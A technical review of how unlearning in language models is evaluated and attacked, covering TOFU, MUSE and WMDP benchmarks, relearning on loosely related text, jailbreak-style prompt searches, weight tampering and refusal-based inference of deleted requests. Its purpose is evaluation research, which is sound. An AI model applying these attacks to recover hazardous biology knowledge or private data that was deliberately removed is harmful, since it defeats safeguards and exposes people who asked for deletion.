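Researchers doubted that developers could delete private facts from a language model even before there were benchmarks to measure deletion. Patil, Hase and Bansal warned in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?* (2023) that sensitive information can remain in a model's weights after a developer has edited the model or applied unlearning. Maini and colleagues repeated the warning in January 2024, when they introduced TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors. MUSE, which uses news articles and the Harry Potter books, followed that July. Both benchmarks compare the unlearned model with a reference model, which should be stricter than checking whether the unlearned model still answers correctly. Researchers have nonetheless recovered answers and passages from models that score well on these benchmarks.

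### Forget quality

For each question about a forgotten author, TOFU compares how probable the model finds a correct answer and several wrong ones:

$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{\hat a\in A} P(\hat a|q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a|q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

Here q is the question, ã is a paraphrase of the correct answer, and A is a set of five answers that keep its wording but change the fact. The exponents turn the probability of a whole answer into an average per token, so that longer answers aren't penalized. This truth ratio is well below 1 for a model that has learned the fact and closer to 1 for one that hasn't.

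The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the truth ratios of all the forget questions between the unlearned model and the reference model. For every possible value of the ratio, it calculates the share of questions below that value in each model, and it keeps the largest difference between the two shares. Forget quality is the p-value of that difference. With 400 forget questions, the test separates the extremes easily. Maini and colleagues got a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ when they compared a Llama model trained on all the authors with its reference model.

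The test is much weaker on the smallest task, where the model forgets two authors and there are only 40 questions. The largest difference can reach 12 of the 40 questions, or 30 percentage points, while forget quality stays just above the usual threshold of 0.05. With 400 questions, a difference of about 10 points is enough to fail.

The truth ratio also doesn't show the absolute probability of the correct answer. Suppose all the answers are ten tokens long, and an unlearned model gives each token an average probability of 0.8 in the correct answer and 0.72 in the wrong ones, for a truth ratio of 0.9. A reference model with averages of 0.3 and 0.27 has the same ratio. But the unlearned model writes the correct answer verbatim in 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of its replies, while the reference model does so about six times in a million. If the two models' ratios matched like this on every question,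 forget quality would be a perfect 1. The test also pools the questions, so unusually high ratios on some can offset low ratios on others, where the model has retained too much knowledge.

*Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) reports that forget quality also changes significantly when researchers score a model with the original answers instead of the paraphrases. Researchers still use forget quality and now tune their methods to it. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (October 2026) combines forget quality with utility in one number and uses the result to pick each method's settings. It improves on the original in one way, by computing forget quality over all the deletion requests so far, so a method loses points if a later deletion brings back what an earlier one had hidden.

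### The MUSE scores

MUSE scores verbatim recall, knowledge and privacy separately. To test recall, researchers give the model the beginning of a passage from the forget set and compare its continuation with the real one. To test knowledge, they ask questions about the text. Both tests use ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order. The privacy test asks whether an outsider could tell that the model once trained on the text:

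$$\text{PrivLeak} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{reference}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{reference}}}$$

AUC is the probability that a random passage from the forget set looks less familiar to the model than a random passage it never trained on. At 0.5, an outsider can't tell the two apart using this measure. On the news articles, the reference model's AUC was 0.47. The original model's PrivLeak was −99.8%, which means an AUC of about 0.001, so the forget articles almost always looked more familiar. After NPO with retain training, PrivLeak was +105.8%, which means an AUC of about 0.97. The articles now looked so unfamiliar that an outsider could pick them out almost as reliably as before.

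The table shows part of the news results that Lee and colleagues published with MUSE in 2024.

| Model | Verbatim recall | Answers about forget set | PrivLeak | Answers about retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
| Reference | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0.0 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent, KL term | 27.4 | 50.2 | −96.1 | 44.8 |
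| NPO, retain training | 1.2 | 54.6 | 105.8 | 40.5 |
| NPO, KL term | 26.9 | 49.0 | −95.8 | 45.4 |
| Harry Potter method | 19.7 | 21.2 | 109.6 | 28.3 |

A model unlearned using NPO with retain training almost never reproduced the articles, but it answered questions about them much better than a reference model never trained on them. A newspaper worried about copying might accept that result, but a person named in one of the articles would not. Gradient ascent alone came closest to the reference model on privacy, but left the model with no utility. Utility also fell as the forget set grew from 0.8 to 3.3 million tokens, and with each of four successive deletion requests.

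These scores measure the unlearned model before anyone else modifies it. Later in 2024, Zhang and colleagues recovered much of the unlearned text just by rounding the weights to 4 bits.

### Relearning from loosely related text

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, tested how a little more training affects an unlearned model when the training text does not contain the answers. Their attacker can fine-tune the unlearned model but does not have the original model or the whole forget set.

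The TOFU experiment used gradient ascent to make Phi-1.5, a small open model, forget ten authors. The attack then fine-tuned the model on question-and-answer pairs that left out one book by each author, and it succeeded if the model named that book. A second experiment applied the Harry Potter method to Llama-2-7B, then relearned on a sample of the text that excluded every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger". In both experiments, the attack recovered the missing names more than 70% of the time after light unlearning, but heavier unlearning made them harder to recover. Longer relearning did not always help the attacker, and on TOFU the success rate dropped after 40 steps for every unlearned model.

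The TOFU result is good evidence of suppression, because a model cannot infer an invented book title from text that omits it. Hu and colleagues got a similar result for copyrighted wording. They had a Llama model memorise an excerpt from the fifth Harry Potter novel, unlearned the excerpt, and then fine-tuned the model on GPT-written general facts about the main characters. They then prompted it with the first half of each of 15 chunks of 80 words. Its continuations overlapped with the novel much more than before relearning, especially when the unlearning method was gradient ascent or NPO. The facts contained none of the excerpt, so they could not have taught the model its wording.

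For WMDP, a GPT model used public articles to write general background on 15 test questions, which served as the relearning set. Hu and colleagues checked that this text did not directly answer any test question. They then asked the model being tested 70 WMDP questions without the answer options, and GPT-4 graded the replies from 1 to 10. The next table shows the results for Zephyr-7B when only low-rank adapters were trained during unlearning.

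| Method | After unlearning | After relearning | Share of lost score regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.92 | – | – |
| Gradient ascent | 1.67 | 5.20 | 83% |
| GradDiff | 1.09 | 5.20 | 85% |
| NPO | 1.00 | 5.08 | 83% |

Unlearning that changed all the weights did no better, and gradient ascent's score rose from 1.27 to 6.2. These figures are harder to interpret than the book titles because the background may have taught the model something useful, and some of the gain probably comes from the model writing fluently again. Relearning easily restored the RMU model's multiple-choice answers, but Hu and colleagues could not get it to complete sentences properly.

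They suggest that unlearning losses lower the probability of each token without breaking the links between tokens. To test this, they had Llama-2-7B memorise strings of English first names that repeatedly included "Anthony Mark", then unlearned the strings until the model never produced the pair. They then trained it on strings that stopped at "Anthony". If the original strings had contained the pair seven times, the model produced "Anthony Mark" in every test after 17 steps. With three repetitions it did so in 23% of tests, and with one it never did. So an attacker who knows half of a closely linked pair may recover the other half.

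In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (February 2026), Yoon, Hong and colleagues argue that shared sentence structure matters more for relearning than a shared subject. They first re-examined BLUR, a benchmark whose developers had concluded that relearning works best with text close to the forgotten topic. BLUR's relearning sets differed in size, so the model trained for more steps on some than on others. When they gave every set the same number of steps and took the best result for each, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. On the Harry Potter questions, "Lorem ipsum" filler worked about as well as passages about Harry Potter.

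They then ran a more direct test on TOFU with Llama-2-7B-chat. The attacker wanted the full names of the ten forgotten authors. One relearning set asked other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other asked for the full names of different authors, whom the model was meant to remember. Yoon and colleagues measured structural similarity by the number of single-character edits needed to turn one sentence into the other:

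$$\text{Sim}(s_1, s_2) = 1 - \frac{\text{edits}(s_1, s_2)}{\max(|s_1|, |s_2|)}$$

where |s| is the length of sentence s in characters. The name questions had an average similarity of 0.45 to the target questions, and the questions about the same authors had 0.23. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, relearning on the same authors recovered no names at all, although that set contained the names. Relearning on the names of other authors brought the forgotten ones back within a few steps. NPO and a method called SCRUB showed the same pattern.

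The names of other invented authors do not reveal the forgotten names, so this is unusually clean evidence that the forgotten names were still in the weights. It also suggests that unlearning had mainly taught the model to block a particular form of question, similar to the single inhibitor that Qian and colleagues propose. Hu and colleagues' results do not contradict this, because their most effective relearning texts often shared both subject and structure with the forget set. Yoon and colleagues propose rewriting the forget questions in many structures before unlearning. They report that this suppresses relearning, speeds up forgetting and reduces utility less.

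### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

*Unlearning or Obfuscating?* shows that some forgotten text comes back. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, from May 2025, calls forgetting reversible if brief fine-tuning on the forget set, or on something equivalent, returns the model to roughly its original performance, and irreversible if performance stays low. To be useful, irreversible forgetting must also be confined to the forget set, because a model that permanently loses everything has collapsed.

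The paper tested six methods on Yi-6B, an open model with six billion weights, using scientific abstracts and computer code. The table shows accuracy under gradient ascent, for one deletion request and for a series of 100.

| Setting | Forget set, unlearned | Retain set, unlearned | Forget set, relearned | Retain set, relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 78.9 | 65.5 | – | – |
| 1 request, learning rate 0.000005 | 60.3 | 50.9 | 76.9 | 65.5 |
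| 100 requests, learning rate 0.000005 | 9.1 | 6.2 | 80.0 | 65.0 |
| 100 requests, learning rate 0.00003 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 1.8 |

After 100 unlearning requests, both models appeared ruined, but relearning restored one completely and the other hardly at all. They differed only in learning rate, and a developer could not have told from their accuracy before relearning which one would recover. None of the six methods, at any setting in the main results for these tasks, made a model permanently forget the forget set while keeping its performance on the retain set near the original level.

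Some models ended up more accurate on the forget set than the original, so relearning probably taught them some of the text. The recovery on the retain set is therefore stronger evidence after the single request, since the attacker did not train on that set. The study also casts doubt on using privacy scores alone. After the collapse in the last row, relearning returned the score on the test of whether the model had trained on the text to about its original value, while accuracy stayed at 2%.

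### Changing only the question

Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, considered the weakest attacker they could justify, someone who asks ordinary English questions on the benchmark's subject without using jailbreaks, random character strings or translation. Small changes to the test questions still exposed supposedly forgotten information, or showed that unlearning had damaged retained knowledge far more than the original benchmark indicated.

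Questions that depend on both forgotten and retained information caused particular trouble for unlearning methods. Benchmarks usually keep the two apart, so a method can score well by reacting to the presence of a forgotten name. Such benchmarks don't test how a model responds when asked, for example, which of two authors was born first, if it should remember only one of them. Thaker and colleagues also found that benchmarks encourage developers to fit their methods to the test questions, because some supply no separate data that defines what to forget. Of the 72 unlearning papers from 2024 that they surveyed, 82% used separate forget and retain questions, and almost half relied on one of five benchmarks. The makers of those benchmarks had warned against reading too much into the scores, but most papers that used them did not repeat the warnings.

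In August 2026, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues published a stronger prompt-based test, *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on TOFU and then used four methods to make it unlearn two authors in the dataset. One method, AltPO, penalizes the true answer and rewards plausible alternatives. A second language model wrote and revised prompts that reframed the 40 questions about those authors in eight ways, such as role play or appeals to authority. A third model graded each reply from 0 to 1 by how much of the true answer it revealed, and any grade above 0.2 counted as a success.

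| Method | Forget quality | Attack success, average of eight | Direct rephrasing | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% | 77.5% | 47.5% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% | 80.0% | 45.0% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% | 82.5% | 70.0% |
| Before unlearning | – | 87.5% | – | – |

The three methods with forget quality above 0.91 had attack success rates between 72.8% and 75.3%. The abstract gives an upper figure of 84.3%, but that belongs to RMU, whose forget quality was lower. RMU's lower score means little in itself, because with 40 questions, scores of 0.919 and 0.765 correspond to largest differences of five and six questions.

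The gap between the two measures probably overstates how much knowledge survived. Gupta and colleagues' main results do not include the same attack on a reference model that was never trained on TOFU's fictitious authors, and such a model could also exceed the threshold of 0.2. TOFU answers are full sentences that repeat words from the question, and Maini and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B had a ROUGE score of 0.36 on them before it had trained on any of these authors. Gupta and colleagues' grades had a correlation of 0.92 with ROUGE. Their main example is also easy to guess, since it asks for the birthplace of an author called Al-Kuwaiti. In a check of ten replies, a human judge disagreed with the automatic grader on three, and two of those were wrong answers that the grader had counted as leaks.

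However, some of the leaks probably do reflect knowledge that each method left in the model, because the grades correlated only weakly across methods, with coefficients between −0.02 and 0.29. If the attack mostly rewarded guessable questions, the same questions should have leaked from every model. Attacks that tune the vectors representing the prompt have also extracted TOFU answers, though such attacks can also make a model write text it never learned.

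Translating the questions into seven languages, without adversarial rewording, produced leaks in only 2.95% of cases. The test detected leaks by overlap with the English answer, so it might have missed correct replies in Japanese or Arabic.

### Refusals that reveal the request

A model's refusals can also reveal what it was trained to forget. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (Au, Kurmanji and colleagues, September 2026) describes an attack that looks for the questions a model has learned to refuse. The attacker sees only the model's written replies and has a collection of questions that the model still answers. By combining names and question types from that collection and watching for unusual refusals, the attacker can work out who the deleted information was about and what kind of question it answered.

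One attack was tested against DPO, NPO and LUNAR on three models and three benchmarks, including TOFU. It identified the forgotten person or organisation with 100% accuracy and reconstructed up to 95% of the forgotten questions, using up to 99.7% fewer queries than trying every combination. Standard scores on the forget set did not predict which models would leak this information.

Suppose a hospital's chatbot has unlearned one patient's psychiatric treatment but still knows the patient's address. If it answers every question about the patient except those on psychiatric care, its refusals reveal that the patient had such care. The attack assumes that the person's name also appears in the retained data, so it applies to partial deletions like this one. The experiments also deleted information about only one randomly chosen person or pair. If a company handled thousands of deletion requests,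 its model might give so many odd refusals that each would be harder to interpret.

### What a deletion request achieves

A person who asks for deletion usually cares about one fact, such as an address or a diagnosis. Forget quality measures whether 40 to 400 answers, as a group, resemble those of a model that wasn't trained on the data, so a single fact can survive without changing the score. Unlearning will probably stop a casual user from getting the fact by asking directly. It protects much less against someone who can fine-tune the model, even on text that doesn't mention the person who requested deletion, and a later request from someone else may weaken that protection. If deletion law requires removal, as Ren and colleagues think it may, a high score on TOFU or MUSE would not show that a company has complied.

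Sampling makes the gap wider. TOFU computes its ROUGE scores from greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token and so gives the same reply each time. Maini and colleagues warn that the greedy answer can become wrong while the model still assigns the same probability to the deleted one, and they call this an "illusion of forgetting". Repeated sampling can then bring out the deleted answer, as it did with LUNAR. If the answer has probability p in each reply, the chance of seeing it at least once in n replies is

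$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If p is 1%, the chance of at least one correct answer is 63% after 100 replies and 95% after 300. Keeping that chance below 5% over 1,000 replies would require p to be under about 0.005%. The unlearned model in the earlier example, which had perfect forget quality, would have a 68% chance of giving the correct answer at least once in ten replies.

The person asking still has to recognise the correct reply among the wrong ones. That is easy for a phone number, which anyone can check by calling it, and harder for a diagnosis.

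## Many attacks against many methods

Most of the experiments so far tested a few methods against a few attacks, and each group of researchers chose its own model, forget set and budget. A method that did well may have faced a weak attack. Two benchmarks from 2025 reduce this problem by applying many methods to the same model and attacking them in the same ways. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) published the first in February, in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, and Fan and colleagues published the second in October. The two benchmarks rank the methods differently, mostly because they use different attacks and measure different things.

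### Eleven attacks on 65 models

Che and colleagues used eight methods to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct unlearn the biology knowledge that WMDP tests: GradDiff, RMU, RMU+LAT, RepNoise, ELM, representation rerouting (RR), TAR and PB&J. PB&J looks for projections of the activations that harm performance most on the forget set and least elsewhere. For each method, they trained on 1,600 passages from WMDP's forget set and up to 1,600 from WikiText. They saved each model at eight points during training and added a TAR model released by TAR's developers, for a total of 65 models.

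Five of the eleven attacks change only the prompt. Two use gradients to search for an effective string, one searches for strings to which the model assigns high probability, one has another language model propose and revise the text, and one adds a human-written preface. The other six tamper with the model. One perturbs the vectors that represent the prompt, one perturbs the activations of an early layer, one prunes 15% of the weights, and three fine-tune the model. The fine-tuning attacks change either small adapters or all the weights, and they train on either biology papers or, in the benign version, WikiText. The benign version is a lenient test because WikiText was also the retain set.

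Each attack had to work on every question at once. A string tuned to a single question can force the model to give a particular answer, whether or not the model knows it. One string or perturbation used for the whole test can't force the right answer to each question, so if it raises accuracy, that is better evidence of what the model knows.

Tampering also took less computation. The gradient-guided prompt searches used 2,560 to 25,600 forward passes, while fine-tuning used 1 to 16 forward passes and as many backward passes. The passes differ in length, so these counts are only a rough measure of computation.

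### The unlearning score

To compare the models before any attack, Che and colleagues combined forgetting and utility in one score:

$$S(M') = \frac{\left[W(M) - W(M')\right] - \left[U(M) - U(M')\right]}{W(M) - W_{\text{chance}}}$$

Here M is the original model, M′ is the unlearned one, W is accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, and U is utility. A score of 1 means accuracy fell to chance without loss of utility, and the original model scores 0. Utility is a weighted average of two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and AGIEval, which count for a quarter each, and MT-Bench, which counts for half. MT-Bench requires long written answers, so it detects a loss of fluency that the exams miss.

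RR, for example, lowered WMDP accuracy from 0.70 to 0.26, a drop of 0.44, while its weighted utility fell only from about 0.65 to 0.64. Its score is therefore (0.44 − 0.01)/0.45, or 0.96. TAR lowered accuracy by almost as much, 0.42, but its utility fell by 0.38, so its score is 0.09.

The table shows each method's best checkpoint by this score. Accuracy is in percent, and the recovered share compares accuracy after the strongest tampering attack with the original model's 70%.

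| Method | Unlearning score | Written answers (MT-Bench, 0 to 1) | WMDP biology, no attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Recovered share, tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.00 | 0.78 | 70 | 75 | 71 | – |
| RR | 0.96 | 0.76 | 26 | 28 | 66 | 91% |
| ELM | 0.95 | 0.76 | 24 | 38 | 71 | 102% |
| PB&J | 0.85 | 0.78 | 31 | 32 | 64 | 85% |
| RMU | 0.84 | 0.68 | 26 | 34 | 57 | 70% |
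| RepNoise | 0.78 | 0.71 | 29 | 30 | 65 | 88% |
| RMU+LAT | 0.73 | 0.71 | 32 | 39 | 64 | 84% |
| GradDiff | 0.17 | 0.13 | 25 | 27 | 67 | 93% |
| TAR | 0.09 | 0.12 | 28 | 29 | 36 | 19% |

The original model, in the first row, serves as a control. The best prompt attack raised its accuracy by five points, so a gain of that size does not have to come from undoing the unlearning. The best tampering attack raised it by only one point, to 71%, the same accuracy as the attacked ELM model. ELM had therefore lost all its effect, and its share of 102% is not a sign that the attack taught the model anything new.

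Prompts recovered little from most of the models. RR, RepNoise and PB&J gained one or two points, and ELM gained the most, 14 points. Prompts can recover more than these attacks did. In Jang and colleagues' later tests, Hindi filler text raised an ELM version of the same Llama model to 54.7%, compared with 38% here. Che and colleagues also tried translation and prompts with many solved examples, but dropped both because they consistently failed.

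Tampering reversed at least 31 points of the effect of each of the six methods that had kept the model fluent. RMU kept the largest share of its effect, about 30% of its original reduction in accuracy. If we assume that tampering leaves general ability unchanged and recalculate the scores using the accuracy after tampering, RR's score falls from 0.96 to 0.07, PB&J's from 0.85 to 0.12 and RMU's from 0.84 to 0.16. TAR's falls to −0.09, which is worse than leaving the original model alone, because the damage to its utility outweighs the knowledge it still hides.

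### Sixteen steps, or one

Che and colleagues also attacked the best model from each method with nine fine-tuning set-ups. They report that every method that preserved utility lost more than 30 points within 16 steps and with at most 128 texts. But according to their appendix, four of the set-ups exceeded these limits, with 400 texts and either 25 or 50 steps. The other five used 64 texts and between 1 and 16 steps.

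One of the five runs was a single training step on 64 biology papers from WMDP's retain set, which leaves out the hazardous topics. That step alone raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. One update on 64 harmless papers can hardly teach a model the answers to hundreds of questions about hazardous biology, so most of the knowledge must already have been in the weights.

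TAR was the exception, as only one of the nine set-ups raised its accuracy by more than ten points. That increase is still larger than the eight points in the table, so the share recovered from TAR was at least 24%, not 19%. Che and colleagues call TAR's resistance unremarkable because the model often struggled to write fluent text. In their TAR runs, they also simulated attacks of 16 steps, while the developers had used 64, so the benchmark does not show how well TAR works at full strength.

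### Asking for an answer in words

Che and colleagues measured knowledge only with multiple-choice questions. Fan and colleagues tested twelve methods, including six of the same eight, and also had the models answer in their own words. The entailment score is the share of questions for which a separate classifier judged that the model's reply implied the correct answer. Before each question, the model saw two examples of a short answer, so that it would not fail just by using the wrong format.

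The table gives the scores before any attack. The last column repeats the test with GPT-4o mini as the judge.

| Method | Family | Entailment score | GPT-4o mini as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| GradDiff | Lowers output probabilities | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| NPO | Lowers output probabilities | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| SimNPO | Lowers output probabilities | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| NPO+SAM | Lowers output probabilities | 0.00 | 0.00 |
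| NPO+IRM | Lowers output probabilities | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| RMU | Disrupts activations | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| RR | Disrupts activations | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| RMU+LAT | Disrupts activations | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| TAR | Disrupts activations | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ELM | Substitutes or refuses | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| DPO | Substitutes or refuses | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| IDK+AP | Substitutes or refuses | 0.07 | 0.08 |

The ranking of methods changes considerably when models answer in their own words. ELM had the lowest multiple-choice accuracy in Che and colleagues' benchmark, but here it answered more than a third of the questions correctly without any attack, more than any other method. NPO and RMU had about the same multiple-choice accuracy, but the RMU model gave eight times as many correct free-form answers as the NPO model. The ranking did not depend on the judge, and the confidence intervals were narrow compared with the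 differences between families.

Someone with a good general education who had never studied virology would still get a few of these questions right. But four models got none, which suggests that they had lost the ability to answer questions at all. Their utility on written tasks also suggests this.

Fan and colleagues then ranked the methods on forgetting and utility together, each measured both ways. RMU came first, SimNPO did best among the methods that lower output probabilities, and DPO did best among those that substitute or refuse. DPO had a poor reputation because it gained nothing on MMLU, but the text it produced stayed close to the original model's. IDK+AP, which trains the model directly towards a fixed refusal, came last. Its utility improved when Fan and colleagues ran a little DPO training first.

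### Relearning and unrelated fine-tuning

For the relearning attack, Fan and colleagues trained each model on 400 forget passages. For the unrelated attack, they trained it on 8,000 examples from one of three tasks: solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K), judging whether a film review is positive (SST-2), or judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI). Training on the forget passages undid more of the unlearning, even though there were fewer of them.

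Among the methods without special protection, GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO generally withstood relearning better than RMU, RR, ELM and DPO. Unrelated fine-tuning could reverse this order, undoing NPO more than RMU. DPO resisted unrelated fine-tuning best among the refusal methods, but held up less well against relearning.

Adding SAM, IRM or TAR's simulated attacks improved resistance to both. RMU+LAT did not consistently improve on RMU, perhaps because its training guards only against perturbations close to those used in training. Fan and colleagues plotted the loss around the trained weights and found a smooth surface for TAR and a jagged one for RMU+LAT. Part of IRM's success came from overlap between training and testing, because NPO+IRM used a dataset of school mathematics problems during unlearning to make the result stable, and that dataset was also one of the three unrelated tasks.

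Fan and colleagues repeated the comparison of NPO and RMU on Qwen2.5-14B, a larger model from Alibaba. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Measurement on Qwen2.5-14B | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP accuracy after unlearning | 36 | 32 |
| After fine-tuning on mathematics problems | 60 | 32 |
| After fine-tuning on film reviews | 53 | 36 |
| After fine-tuning on sentence pairs | 70 | 35 |
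| After relearning on forget data | 69 | 79 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72 | 76 |
| Mathematics problems solved | 0 | 90 |
| Instructions followed | 14 | 45 |

NPO's advantage under relearning is small in this test, since the NPO and RMU models both recovered most of the accuracy they had lost. Training the NPO model on pairs of everyday sentences, which contain no virology, restored as much WMDP accuracy as training it on the hazardous texts. So much of NPO's apparent forgetting on this model was a general inability to answer, which training on any sensible text could repair. The everyday sentences barely changed the RMU model's accuracy, but relearning raised it by 47 points, so that model also still had the knowledge.

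### Why the two rankings differ

The benchmarks overlap less than their size suggests. GradDiff is the only method in Che and colleagues' list that lowers output probabilities, and their GradDiff model could hardly write. Their results therefore provide no evidence about NPO or SimNPO, the best methods of this type in Fan and colleagues' ranking.

The two groups' results conflict most on GradDiff. It lost 93% of its effect under Che and colleagues' tampering, more than RMU or RR, but Fan and colleagues found it more resistant to relearning than either. Che and colleagues report the strongest of several attacks on each model. Fan and colleagues gave every model the same relearning run, which treats all methods alike but can miss the setting that breaks a particular one, as the first tests of TAR did. The two groups also trained GradDiff with different amounts of forget text and different weights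 on the two losses, so the models they attacked may not have been very similar.

The two groups also disagree about prompts. In Che and colleagues' tests, prompts raised the RR model's accuracy by only two points and RMU's by eight. Fan and colleagues found such methods more vulnerable to jailbreaks than those that lower output probabilities. The attacks differed in strength. Che and colleagues used GCG, which RMU's noise hampers, while Fan and colleagues used an enhanced version, and Łucki and colleagues had already shown that adapting the search to RMU can make a large difference. ELM was the weakest method against prompts in both benchmarks.

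Robustness rankings also depend on the measure used. Fan and colleagues rank methods by how much accuracy rises after an attack, which favours models too damaged to answer. This measure also ignores how much accuracy each method had removed to begin with. In Che and colleagues' results, tampering raised accuracy by 31 points for RMU and 32 for RMU+LAT. But RMU had removed 44 points and RMU+LAT only 38, so tampering recovered 70% of the loss for RMU and 84% for RMU+LAT.

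### Comparisons from 2026

Later comparisons have mostly covered a wider range of models and methods. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) tests fourteen methods, nine of them related to preference optimization, on Llama models with one, three and eight billion weights. Its attacks range from tuning input vectors or small adapters to retraining all the weights. But the paper uses the comparison to support a new method, margin calibration, and it relies mainly on TOFU, so a good result there may not carry over to knowledge from the original training.

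In their August study of TOFU, Gupta and colleagues also included methods that leave the weights unchanged and rely on instructions in the prompt. These methods cannot remove knowledge from the model, however well they score. RMU did poorly in that study but had resisted ordinary prompts fairly well on WMDP, which suggests that its performance depends on the kind of knowledge as well as on the attack.

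*On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (Lin, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared thirteen methods on a small Qwen vision-language model. The model had to stop naming three celebrities from their photographs but still name seven others. Most methods adapted from language models failed before any attack. NPO stopped the model from naming the three in 99.7% of cases, but the model then named the other seven only 4.7% of the time, down from 81.1% originally. RMU stopped the model from naming the three in 54% of cases. With a short hint about the person's background, that fell to 21%, about the same as for the untreated model without a hint.

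HFRU, the best method before the attacks, hid the three faces 99.7% of the time, while the model still named the others 99.1% of the time. Hints did not weaken it. HFRU comes from the same group as the comparison. It retrains only the part of the model that processes images and leaves the language part unchanged, so it presumably removes the face from the model but not the information about the person.

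Most methods failed when the attacker trained the model further on photographs of the forgotten celebrities. SLUG lost more than 80% of its effect when the attacker used 1% of the forget set, about a dozen photographs. Mmunlearner, which updates only selected weights, lasted longest and weakened markedly only when the attacker used at least half of the set. The photographs were paired with the original model's answers, so the attack partly retaught the names. Training on unrelated pictures did not bring the names back, but it also made the model forget the celebrities it was supposed to keep, so this is a poor test of whether it had really forgotten the three.

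### Which families held up best

For a model that users can reach only through a company's interface, the evidence best supports methods that disrupt activations. RR and PB&J scored within 0.02 of the original model on written answers, and ordinary prompts recovered almost none of the targeted knowledge. RMU had the best balance of forgetting and utility in Fan and colleagues' ranking, and unrelated fine-tuning hardly affected it on Qwen. The evidence is weaker against someone who can adapt a prompt search to the model's activations. Free-form questions also still drew out about a sixth to a fifth of the answers.

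No family of methods is safe from an attacker who can fine-tune on related text. Among the fluent models in Che and colleagues' tests, RMU lost the least suppression, but it still lost 70%. NPO and its variants probably resist a short relearning run better, as both Łucki and colleagues and Fan and colleagues found, but they damage the model's ability to write, and some of the resistance may come only from that damage. SAM and IRM increased resistance in tests by the group that developed them for unlearning. TAR kept the most accuracy suppressed, but the model was of little use for other tasks.

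Methods that make a model refuse or give substitute answers offer the weakest protection. ELM had one of the best scores before any attack, but it failed against prompts, free-form questions and tampering. DPO did better, and a developer who only wants polite refusals and an otherwise unchanged model could reasonably choose it. However, the DPO model still revealed about a quarter of the answers to plain questions.

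Neither benchmark includes the methods with the strongest results against relearning, such as Xiao and colleagues' method, which makes changes along minor directions of the activations. Those results come from the methods' own developers, and outside tests have often found less resistance than developers claimed. Hossain cites an assessment that developers of tamper-resistant models often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while independent testers have confirmed only several hundred.

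Both benchmarks also omit distillation into new weights, and the two distillation methods in *Crossing the Margin Cliff* adjust a model after training, like the paper's other twelve methods. The best evidence of removal still comes from Lee and colleagues' randomly initialized student models, but those models were very small, and nobody has fully tested the approach on hazardous knowledge.

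## What one attack predicts about others

An auditor deciding whether an unlearned model is safe to release can try only a few attacks. Others will invent new ones after the release, and nobody can search every prompt, because there are far more possible 20-token strings than particles in the known universe. The auditor's attacks therefore show only the minimum that an attacker could recover. Che and colleagues borrow a principle from engineering, where designers make buildings withstand several times the expected load. An auditor could likewise test a model by fine-tuning it, even if the public will reach it only through a chat window. This helps only if results under stronger attacks predict results under weaker ones. Che and colleagues tested this on their 65 unlearned models, using prompt attacks as stand-ins for attacks not yet invented.

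### Principal components

The results form a 65 × 11 matrix with one row per model and one column per attack. Each entry is the number of points by which that attack raised that model's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions. Principal component analysis then shows whether a few patterns account for most of the differences between rows. The table gives a made-up example with four models and three attacks.

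| Model | Gain from attack A | Gain from attack B | Gain from attack C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| 3 | 30 | 40 | 35 |
| 4 | 40 | 30 | 35 |

Each attack gains 25 points on average. Subtracting 25 leaves −15, −5, 5 and 15 for A, −5, −15, 15 and 5 for B, and −10, −10, 10 and 10 for C. Two patterns produce all twelve numbers:

$$s = (-10, -10, 10, 10), \qquad d = (-5, 5, -5, 5)$$

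$$A = s + d, \qquad B = s - d, \qquad C = s$$

The pattern s is a general weakness of models 3 and 4, which all three attacks exploit. The pattern d is a difference between A and B. The squared entries of s add up to 400 and appear in three columns, for a total of 1,200. Those of d add up to 100 and appear in two columns, for a total of 200. So s explains 1,200/1,400, or 86%, of the variation, and d the other 14%. Anyone who has the results of A and B can calculate those of C without running it.

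Che and colleagues also multiplied each row by the square root of the model's unlearning score, which combines forgetting and utility. This made each model's influence on the result proportional to its score, so models that had barely forgotten anything, or could barely write, had little effect. Three components explained 89% of the variation, compared with about 27% if the eleven attacks had been unrelated and equally variable. The first component mainly separated the two fine-tuning attacks that used biology papers from the other nine.

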